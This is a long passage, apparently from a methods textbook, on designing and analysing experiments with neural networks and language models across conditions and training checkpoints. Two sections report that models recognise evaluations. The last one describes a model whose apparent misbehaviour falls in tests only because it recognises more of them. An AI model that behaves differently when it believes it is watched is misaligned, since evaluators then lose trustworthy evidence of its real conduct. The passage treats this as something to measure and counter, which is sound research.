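Most of the attention-schema experiments compared agents that had trained separately. To find out how an instruction, a picture or a lesion affects an existing network, a researcher can test the same network under every condition. Many lesion studies do this by giving one model the same questions before and after the damage. This within-subject design suits networks even better than people, because a researcher can return a network to almost exactly the same state before each test.

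### Why paired comparisons are precise

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model answers better when the prompt includes a worked example. The researcher scores the model's answers to 100 questions, once with the example and once without. Some questions are harder than others, so the scores vary a lot within each condition, but a hard question tends to get a low score in both. Subtracting one score from the other for each question removes most of this shared difficulty. The variance of the difference is

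$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across questions. If both standard deviations are 20 and the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 400 + 400 − 640 = 160. The standard error of the average difference is then $\sqrt{160/100}$, or 1.26 points. If the researcher had used a different set of 100 questions for each condition, the correlation would be zero, the variance 800 and the standard error 2.83. Matching the paired design would take 500 questions per condition.

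The same reasoning applies to two models that answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. A paired test needs 8 points, and a paired test that also averages over repeated attempts needs between 2 and 4.

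A model can give different answers to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the uncertainty this causes, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance of the average score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

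Researchers often try to avoid randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable next word. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that averaging can't remove. The model now always gets a question right if it would have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time.

### What resetting removes

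Besides practice and tiredness, carryover from one condition to the next can affect within-subject experiments on people, so the order of questions can change the answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When pollsters asked about Clinton first, 50% of respondents said he was honest, compared with 57% when they asked about him after Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton.

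Simple repetition could produce roughly these figures. Suppose half of the respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. Gore's and Clinton's ratings in second place would then both be 59%, halfway between 50% and 68%. Kang notes that this model does badly on other polls, so people's carry-over must be more complicated.

If a network's weights stay fixed and each run starts with an empty memory, the network can't practise, tire or remember its previous answer, so the order of the conditions can't affect it. Wang points out that people can't forget their earlier thoughts and so can't give an independent second answer.

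A researcher can also reset a network to a point in the middle of a task. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a plan to save a model's state after it has worked on a problem, copy the state into eight branches, and request the answer in a different language in each branch. Because the branches have identical histories, any systematic difference between the answers must come from the requested language. Zhu and Wang also plan to randomise the order of the branches, because they will measure time and energy, which depend on the computer's temperature. They have not yet reported results.

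Resetting is less reliable when the model runs on a company's servers. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that companies update models without notice, that chat websites may keep memories of earlier conversations, and that research software sometimes returns a stored reply instead of a new one. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at zero temperature produced 80 different texts.

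If an agent keeps learning during the test or saves notes for later sessions, practice in one condition can affect its results in the next. The researcher then has to restore the weights and delete the notes between conditions.

### Carry-over within a conversation

A language model's memory of a conversation is the text so far, and each new answer can depend on all of it. When a researcher asks ten questions in one conversation, the earlier questions and answers can therefore influence later answers, much as they can in an interview with one person.

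Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much a model's first answer affects its second. It would not have been enough to ask "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" and to correlate the answers, since the model might connect the two ideas even without having answered the first question. Instead, Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's place as its first answer and then asked the second question. The two conversations were identical except for that one word. The effect, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is

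$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers yes rather than no to the second question $q_2$. If the probability of yes is 0.6 after a first "Yes" and 0.4 after a first "No", the two values of $\ell$ are 0.41 and −0.41, and the coupling is about 0.81. A negative coupling means that the first answer pushes the second the other way.

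Armstrong tested 22 models on 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 topics, asking each pair in both orders. Each first answer added a pattern to the model's running sum, and questions with more similar patterns tended to be more strongly coupled. Ablating a single pattern shared by all topics left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while ablating a random pattern left most of it.

The attention heads that responded to the pattern varied more. Ten heads carried the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 billion weights or more. In one model, changing the system prompt reversed the effect of these heads. A correction for carry-over that works under one system prompt may therefore fail under another.

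The experiment is good evidence that a model's earlier answer affects its next one, but weaker evidence of how often this changes what the model says. If the probability of yes falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 2.3, which is a large coupling, but the model still says yes almost every time.

Longer conversations can shift a model's answers gradually. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard questionnaire. Across 50 fresh conversations, 30% of question-condition combinations produced the same score every time. But when the same conversation continued for nine neutral exchanges, scores rose in four of five models.

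The choice of measure also affects the result. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models assigned a strongly marked personality changed by only 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, while ratings of their behavior fell by 3.5 points. A researcher who used only the self-report questionnaire would have concluded that the personality was stable.

*CAPE* (2025) observes that most personality tests for language models leave out the conversation history, and proposes including it. Testing in fresh conversations gives cleaner comparisons, but people often use models in long conversations. A researcher can test both ways and use the difference in results to measure carry-over from earlier turns.

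### Balancing the order

Experimenters who can't reset their subjects vary the order of the conditions. A common scheme is the Latin square, in which each condition appears once in each position. With three conditions, one group gets the order ABC, another BCA and a third CAB. This balances the effects of practice and fatigue but not carry-over, because B directly follows A in two of the orders and never directly follows C. Using all six possible orders balances carry-over as well.

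Researchers can give each condition to a fresh copy of a network, but the order within a single prompt still matters. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), 21 language models were over 14 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice questions when the relevant passage came before the question and options than when it came after. This happens because a transformer's causal mask lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. When the options come first, the model processes them without access to the passage and can use it only at the end.

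Models also favour certain answer labels. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which one model, given 1,000 balanced questions, chose option A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Asking each question many times with the options in the same order would only measure this bias more precisely. It is better to use the same number of queries to ask each question with the options in different positions. In a comparison that Didenko and colleagues describe, this brought two models' judgements slightly closer to people's than repeated sampling did.

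Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders and swapped the labels that stood for yes and no. Swapping the labels changed several conclusions about order effects. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the data could show complete reversals but hardly any of the gradual shifts found in polls. Kang recommends checking for such lopsided probabilities before treating them as the opinions of a population.

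### When the model recognises the test

Psychologists often keep volunteers from knowing which condition they are in. Lin argues that this is harder with a language model, because it infers a whole situation from small cues. If a researcher raises a product's price from $5 to $8 to see whether the model would still buy it, the model may take the change as a sign that all prices have risen. The researcher would then be measuring the effect of general inflation instead of the effect of that product's price.

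The test may also have appeared in the model's training data. Lin reports that GPT-4 scored 97.5% on a version of a false-belief test in which an object was in a box, but 0% when the object was on the box. The model had probably learned the form of the familiar puzzle rather than worked out what the character knew. Researchers can check for this by writing new versions with the same logic and comparing the scores.

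Models can recognise a test they have never seen before. Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real case, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If one condition of an experiment looks more like a test than the other, pairing the measurements doesn't separate the effect of the condition from the effect of recognising the test. Models' ability to recognise tests may also change during training.

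### A psychology laboratory for agents

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is a simulated laboratory inside a three-dimensional game. An agent stands in front of a virtual computer screen, looks at a red cross to start each trial, and answers by looking at an item on the screen. The tasks come from psychology and include finding a letter among others, noticing that a picture has changed, and judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. People can do the same tasks with a mouse.

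Psychlab adjusts the difficulty as the agent plays. A third of the trials are at the current level, a third are one level harder, and the rest are at random levels up to the current one. If the agent gets at least 75% of the harder trials right, the level goes up. If it gets fewer than half of the trials at the current level right, the level goes down. The result is a threshold, such as the smallest letter the agent can read, which is easier to compare between agents and people than an average game score.

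In tests, an agent called UNREAL saw less sharply than people did at the same screen resolution, and it learned faster about large objects than about small ones. Adding a simple version of the eye's sharp central vision improved its performance both in the laboratory and in a laser tag game that had not been designed for the purpose.

Resetting doesn't remove the difference in practice between these agents and people. A person can understand a task from a sentence of instructions and finish the experiment in an hour, but these agents understood no language and had to learn each task through rewards. Leibo and colleagues therefore compare them to laboratory monkeys, which may train for months and develop habits that people in the same experiment never form. A difference in behavior between an agent and a person could come from the amount of training.

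### Asking the same thing twice

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives similar results when repeated. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 between people's scores on a personality questionnaire and their scores eight weeks later. Low reliability limits how strongly a test's scores can correlate with other measures, because random error weakens the correlation. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63, even with something measured perfectly.

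*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports questionnaire answers from 50 models. Three statements appeared twice with identical prompts. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.55. Single answers were therefore not very reliable, but averages were much more so. For 35 statements that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average answers in one had a correlation of 0.915 with their averages in the other.

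These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. The human correlation measures whether people change over eight weeks, while a model with fixed weights can differ between two tests only because of randomness, the surrounding text or a software change. Lin therefore recommends also testing whether a model gives the same answers when the questions are worded differently. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study that gave models an anxiety questionnaire in alternative versions and with the answer options in random order. The results were acceptably reliable for only six of the 12 models.

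The ranking of models on a test can be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two defensible actions in scenarios about cultural values. Changing the model's role, the topic, the language or the temperature could move the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking stayed much the same. A single score from such a test therefore describes a model's values poorly, though it may still be useful for comparing models.

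### What counts as a subject

Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, one answer to one question, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that the researcher samples or treats independently. The experimental unit depends on the claim.

| Claim | Experimental unit | What adds evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This model does better with a worked example | Question | More questions |
| This model's personality score is stable | Separate conversation | More fresh conversations |
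| Polite prompts make this model more helpful | Wording of the prompt | More polite and rude wordings |
| This training method makes networks more cautious | Training run | More seeds |
| Language models in general are cautious | Model | More models, from different developers |

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were independent. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (Vasishth and Nicenboim, 2016) gives an example from reading experiments. If each participant reads three sentences of each type, the researcher should average the three reading times for each type and analyse one difference per participant. Treating every sentence as a separate participant makes the statistical test invalid.

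The statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of how much such repetition matters, the design effect:

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers from each network, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between networks. This is a different correlation from the one between paired conditions. Suppose a researcher collects 50 answers from each of 10 networks and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 500/25.5, or roughly 20, independent ones. A researcher who treats all 500 as independent will report a standard error about five times too small.

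Collecting more answers from the same networks would hardly help. Even a million answers from each of the 10 networks would be equivalent to no more than 20 independent answers, whereas 25 answers from each of 20 networks would be equivalent to about 38. Pairing can help, because subtracting each network's results in one condition from its results in the other removes that network's general tendency. The researcher should then calculate $\rho$ from the differences, which will be small if all the networks respond to the treatment in about the same way.

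Questions can form clusters too. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. On a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Its method resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

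These corrections work poorly with few clusters. Didenko and colleagues note that when the experimental unit is the model and a study has 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time. Lin advises treating a study of fewer than five models as a description of those models only.

Lin's workflow, which first appeared in 2025, puts these rules in order for psychological research on language models. Researchers decide what they want to claim, build and check the measure, design the experiment, run it while recording the model version and date, analyse the answers in their clusters, and limit their conclusions to what they tested. To check a measure, Lin suggests repeating it in 5 to 100 separate sessions, or until the average is precise enough, and then testing other wordings.

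In Lin's example, a researcher interested in a model's "selfhood" instead measures how consistently the model describes itself across situations. This narrower name describes only what the test can show. The workflow is a tutorial without data of its own, so there is no evidence yet that studies that follow it replicate better. Its statistical rules, though, are standard in other sciences and can be justified separately from the workflow.

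### How much sibling networks differ

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified pictures about equally well, but their middle and later layers represented the pictures in substantially different ways. The team concluded that researchers who use networks as models of the brain should study groups of them rather than a single network.

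Behaviour can also differ, even when the usual test scores match. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen gave 100 copies of a trained language model the same further training, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher who had trained only one copy could have concluded that this training method teaches word order or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

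In later work on single units, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). They found that only 1% to 5% of units consistently responded to the same text as a unit in the other models. The 2025 study of GPT-2 described earlier found that ablating such shared units does more damage than ablating others, so sibling networks may agree more on their most important units. This is a reason to look for the same unit in several siblings before deciding that it is important.

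The word "seed" does not always make clear what a study repeated. Armstrong reports results for three seeds, but each is a different set of subjects given to the same trained models. These repetitions show that the result holds for other questions, but they don't show that it would hold if the models were trained again. Armstrong tested 22 models, which makes it somewhat less likely that the result is an accident of training, though many of them belong to the same families.

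Training several siblings is practical for small networks, but the largest models usually come from a single training run. When such a model has an unusual trait, researchers can rarely tell whether the trait came from the design, the data or the random seed.

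## Following a network through its training

Checkpoints from a training run can show when a model's unusual trait appeared and what else was changing at the time. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers too often treat a model as a fixed object when it is a snapshot of a process. They want researchers to predict a trait before a run ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design runs that reliably produce the traits they want. Prediction has had some success. In one case, researchers could predict how much text a finished model would memorise more accurately from checkpoints partway through its training than from smaller, fully trained models.

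### Designing a longitudinal study

In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia language models together with checkpoints saved during training, which let outside researchers study how the models changed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) describe the schedule in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. The developers saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, for a total of 154 checkpoints. The early checkpoints are closer together because a network changes fastest at the start. Saving every step would be impractical, because a checkpoint of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The 154 checkpoints of that model take about 2 terabytes, and 143,000 would take about 2,000 terabytes.

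The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date an event. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 correspond to about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If an ability appears between two of these checkpoints, researchers can't tell from the data whether it took ten steps or several hundred to develop.

Researchers run the same tests with the same scoring at every checkpoint. Child psychologists can't do this for long, because a two-year-old and an eight-year-old need different tests, and a child who takes the same test every year improves through practice. Testing a checkpoint doesn't change its weights, but the training data may contain the test questions, and later checkpoints have then had more chances to memorise them. A test can also be too hard for the early checkpoints or too easy for the late ones, so that scores stay flat while the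 network changes.

A training run is one experimental unit, however many checkpoints it has. Claims about training in general require several runs with different seeds. Pythia models of different sizes are a poor substitute because they were all trained on the same data.

In a branching experiment, researchers copy a checkpoint and train the copies differently. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained image networks for some number of steps, copied each one, and trained the two copies on the same pictures in different random orders. Then they mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions. If the copies had separated very early in training, the mixtures performed badly. If they had separated later, the mixtures performed as well as the copies themselves, so the order of the pictures no longer led the networks to incompatible solutions. One small network reached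 this point after about 3% of its training, and ResNet-50 after about 20%.

Researchers can't copy a child, so the closest equivalent is to randomly assign different children to different conditions, which is rarely ethical. In a well-known exception that began in Bucharest around 2000, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 136 children in institutions to foster care. The children in foster care later did better on intelligence tests, and those who had moved at a younger age gained more. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups strong evidence, but the comparison between ages is weaker because a child's age at the move depended on how old the child was when the study began. With a network, an experimenter could restart the same network and make the change at any step of training.

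### Sudden changes

A well-known event in the training of language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the name "Ada Byrne" appears in a story and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and raises the score of "Byrne" as the next word. In small models this takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's internal representation, so the later head can find a word that came right after "Ada".

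In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form in a short window early in training, when the loss curve has a visible bump. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it uses earlier text. This advantage grew abruptly in the same window. Models with a single layer, which can't form the two-head mechanism behind induction heads, showed no such change.

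Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appeared in most Pythia models soon after about 2 billion tokens. Immediately afterwards, the models learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. But 2 billion tokens corresponds to about step 1,000, where the checkpoints are far apart, so the timing of the change is only approximate and the data can't show how abrupt it was.

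Some sudden changes in behaviour come after a long period of gradual change inside the network. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on, performs at chance on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining the finished network, they worked out that it represents each number as angles on a circle and adds the numbers by combining the angles:

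$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ sets how far each step of 1 moves around the circle. The network uses only a few values of $w$.

The researchers then ran two kinds of ablation on the earlier checkpoints. When they removed the components for those values of $w$, performance on the training examples got steadily worse from one checkpoint to the next, even while the intact network was still at chance on new examples. When they kept only those components, performance began to improve before the sudden jump. The network was therefore building the general method throughout the flat period, while its memorised answers still interfered on new examples. Accuracy on new examples jumped once training had removed most of the memorised solution.

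This is an unusually convincing explanation of a sudden change, but the researchers could define their measures only because they already knew the network's final method. Warning of such a change in a large model would require measuring a mechanism that nobody has yet identified.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) traced many concepts at once in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. At each checkpoint and layer, they trained probes to read off concepts from human chess, such as the difference in material between the players, and mapped when and where each concept became readable. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that it had first learned what the pieces are worth, then how to keep the king safe, and later which attacks would succeed. The probes could find only concepts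 the researchers had thought to look for, and a readable concept may play no part in choosing a move.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

A sudden improvement in a score doesn't always mean a sudden change in the network. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are correct. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$. In the following invented run, the network improves by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next.

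| Checkpoint | Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would think the network learned almost nothing in the first half of the run. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in larger language models because of measures like the one in that column. Reporting a graded measure as well avoids this problem. Tigges and colleagues, for example, tracked the difference between the scores or probabilities of right and wrong answers.

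A smooth average loss can also hide sudden improvements. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found abrupt gains in particular skills only when they separated the loss by type of example. If a network learns a thousand small skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss will fall smoothly.

A graph's axis can also mislead. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, steps 10,000 to 100,000 take up about a fifth of the width, although they make up 63% of the training. A slow change late in the run therefore looks steep. Redrawing the curve on a linear axis is easy and shows whether the steepness comes from the logarithmic scale.

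### Finding the same part again

A unit in a network keeps the same number throughout training, but by the end it may respond to something quite different. Features have no such fixed numbers. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to describe a model's activity as the sum of a few patterns from a list of thousands. Many of these patterns have a recognisable meaning. But autoencoders trained on two checkpoints would learn different lists, and there is no agreed way to match their entries.

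A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints. Its reconstruction of the activity at checkpoint $c$ is

$$\hat{x}_c = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,c} + b_c$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is on the given text, $d_i^{\,c}$ is the feature's pattern at that checkpoint, and $b_c$ is a constant. The activity $f_i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but the pattern can differ. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, training shrinks its pattern there towards zero. Suppose a feature has the pattern (0.03, 0.04) at step 512 and (0.6, 0.8) at step 2,000. The length of the pattern grows from 0.05 to 1, so the feature formed between the two checkpoints.

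Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Some features were present in the random starting network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%), so most must have lasted nearly to the end.

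Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. The late appearance of induction features seems to conflict with the early appearance of induction heads. Perhaps a head that can copy any word forms early, while the features in the one layer the researchers examined are more specialised and take longer.

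Ge and colleagues also found that most features had nearly unrelated patterns before and after step 1,000. The crosscoder still counted them as the same features because it identifies a feature by the texts that activate it, not by its pattern. This is reasonable, but it can misrepresent some kinds of change. Suppose a feature responds to "woman" and gradually broadens to all nouns for people. A crosscoder gives a feature only one activity value for each text, shared across all checkpoints, so it would probably show one feature fading and another appearing.

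The crosscoder could mistakenly merge unrelated features or split one feature into several. The researchers argue that its training discourages both errors, though they did see splitting in rare cases. A gradually broadening feature is harder to classify, because it is not obvious whether it should count as the same feature.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when a feature matters as well as when it exists. They studied agreement between subject and verb in three language models with about a billion weights each. For each feature they estimated the effect $E_c$ that ablating it at checkpoint $c$ would have on the margin between the right and wrong verb, and then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

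$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_k |E_k|}$$

In Pythia, a feature for the word ending "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. Features for particular words and endings tended to matter earlier than features for grammatical categories.

The formula takes absolute values, so a feature that helps by 0.2 at one checkpoint and harms by 0.2 at another gets equal shares, just like a feature that helps equally at both. It would be better to publish the signed effects next to the shares.

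The features continued to change after performance had levelled off. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then remained stable. But some features that were important at 4 billion tokens no longer mattered by the end of training, and new ones had appeared. OLMo's accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity continued to change until 3 trillion.

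The third model, BLOOM, learned several languages. Early in training it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, and shared features later replaced many of these. However, the overlap between the ten most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the fall was a stage of learning or a fluctuation. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

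*Putting a Face to Forgetting* proposes the same method for networks that learn several tasks one after another.

 This 2026 paper uses crosscoders to follow what happens to the features of earlier tasks as the network learns new ones.

### Ablation at successive checkpoints

Repeating an ablation at each checkpoint shows whether the network still depends on a part in the same way. Tigges and colleagues did this for the kind of sentence that Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the fully trained Pythia model with 160 million weights, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others then pass on a signal not to choose the repeated name, and finally a third group copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John".

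The individual heads changed during training, although the model's performance remained stable throughout. One head in the fifth layer began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which had learned to continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. Ablating the name-copying head at 10 billion tokens and at 40 billion could therefore lead to opposite but correct conclusions about its importance.

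To test whether the method had changed along with the heads, the researchers identified the heads that filled each role at each checkpoint. For each step of the computation, they then compared the damage from ablating those heads with the damage from ablating all the heads that could have contributed to that step. If removing the signalling heads lowers the margin by 3 points and removing every head that could influence the name-copying heads lowers it by 5, the step scores 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts when heads changed roles. Hu and colleagues cite this as a case where an explanation of the algorithm remains true while the parts that carry it out change.

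This is good evidence that the model kept using the same three steps. But the researchers began the test only once all the types of head had appeared, and they tested for a method they already knew from the finished model, so they could have missed a different method that contributed the remaining share. The sentences are also simple enough that there may be few good ways to complete them, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could show different patterns.

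The heads that take over may reflect compensation that develops during learning, unlike the compensation that follows an ablation within a single forward pass. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair contributes to the stable performance, but they didn't test this. Researchers could test it by copying a checkpoint from before the change, permanently ablating the old head in one copy, and seeing whether the new head takes over sooner there than in the other copy.

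### Order of appearance and cause

An internal mechanism that appears just before an ability did not necessarily produce it. Tigges and colleagues say they can be "reasonably sure" that the heads they studied were responsible for the improvement in performance, since the heads appeared at the same time as the improvement or just before it and contributed most to the answers. Ablation supports the claim that the trained model uses these heads. The timing is weaker evidence, because all the Pythia models received the same data, and something in that data could have produced both the heads and the ability at the same time.

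Olsson and colleagues altered the design of small models to make induction heads easier to form, and both the heads and the improvement in using earlier text appeared sooner. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Researchers can also prevent a mechanism from forming. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a language model in which some attention heads began linking grammatically related words shortly before the model's grammar improved. When they penalised this kind of attention during training, the model's grammatical ability did not develop normally. When they penalised it only briefly at the start, the final model was better than usual. The order of events alone could not have shown that the attention pattern was necessary for the grammar, or that it competed with something else the model could learn.

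Studies of critical periods change the training data instead. Children born with cataracts can have permanently poor vision if surgeons remove the cataracts too late. In work that first appeared in 2017, Alessandro Achille and colleagues imitated this by showing image networks blurred pictures early in training and sharp ones later. If the blurred period lasted beyond a certain point, the networks never fully caught up, even with much more training. Turning the pictures upside down for the same period did no lasting harm.

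The researchers also calculated how sensitive each network's output was to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity rose early in training and then fell, and blurring did the most damage when sensitivity was near its peak. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the loss of sensitivity closed the critical period. The main result is much stronger evidence of causation because the experimenters controlled when the deprivation began and ended.

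Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, combined delayed exposure with ablation. They trained each small model on one of 15 languages and added English at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of a 64,000-step run. The four conditions used separate models with different histories rather than checkpoints of one run, so the study resembles a critical-period experiment more than a longitudinal one.

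The first language's distance from English predicted its interference with English grammar more strongly when English was introduced later in training. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.37, which was not statistically significant, to 0.74. Models introduced to English later were also trained on less of it, which could explain some of this. Issam and colleagues therefore trained other models on the same unequal amounts of the two languages, but mixed them from the beginning. Interference was lower, so the order of the languages had an effect of its own. They also kept the learning rate, the size of the weight adjustments, constant after a short warm-up, because the usual schedule shrinks it during training and would have weakened the effect of English simply because it came late.

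The researchers used a localizer to find the 5% of units in each part of the model that responded most to grammatical sentences, and set them to zero. This lowered accuracy on English grammar by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. In the output of whole layers, however, ablating the chosen units did hardly more damage than ablating random ones.

But when a translation in the first language came before each English sentence, ablating the chosen units in the layer outputs lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. The researchers suggest that the translation moves the grammatical processing into the last layers, which leaves no later layers to repair the damage. That fits what is known about self-repair, but they didn't measure the repair directly.

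### When the meaning of a test changes

Repeated measurement assumes that a test measures the same thing each time, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Language models can violate this assumption by learning to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

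Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests, and that neither rate changes during training. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its overall rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from 9.8% to 8.4%. A researcher who plotted the overall rate across checkpoints would see an apparent improvement, although the model's behaviour in cases it takes to be real had not changed.

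The reported figures come from what the model wrote in its reasoning, which is an imperfect measure of recognition. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and part of the rise could come from the model becoming more inclined to mention suspicions it already had. The finding also comes from a single run, so it can't show how often recognition increases in this way or which part of the training was responsible.

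Branching could help answer the last question. Researchers could copy the checkpoint from just before the rise, continue training one copy as before, and train the other without the tasks they suspect of teaching the model to recognise tests. To measure behaviour separately from recognition, they could also find the pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from real use at each checkpoint, suppress it, and repeat the same test. They would have to find the pattern again each time because its direction may change during training, as the directions of features in Pythia did.

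## Checking the methods where the answer is known

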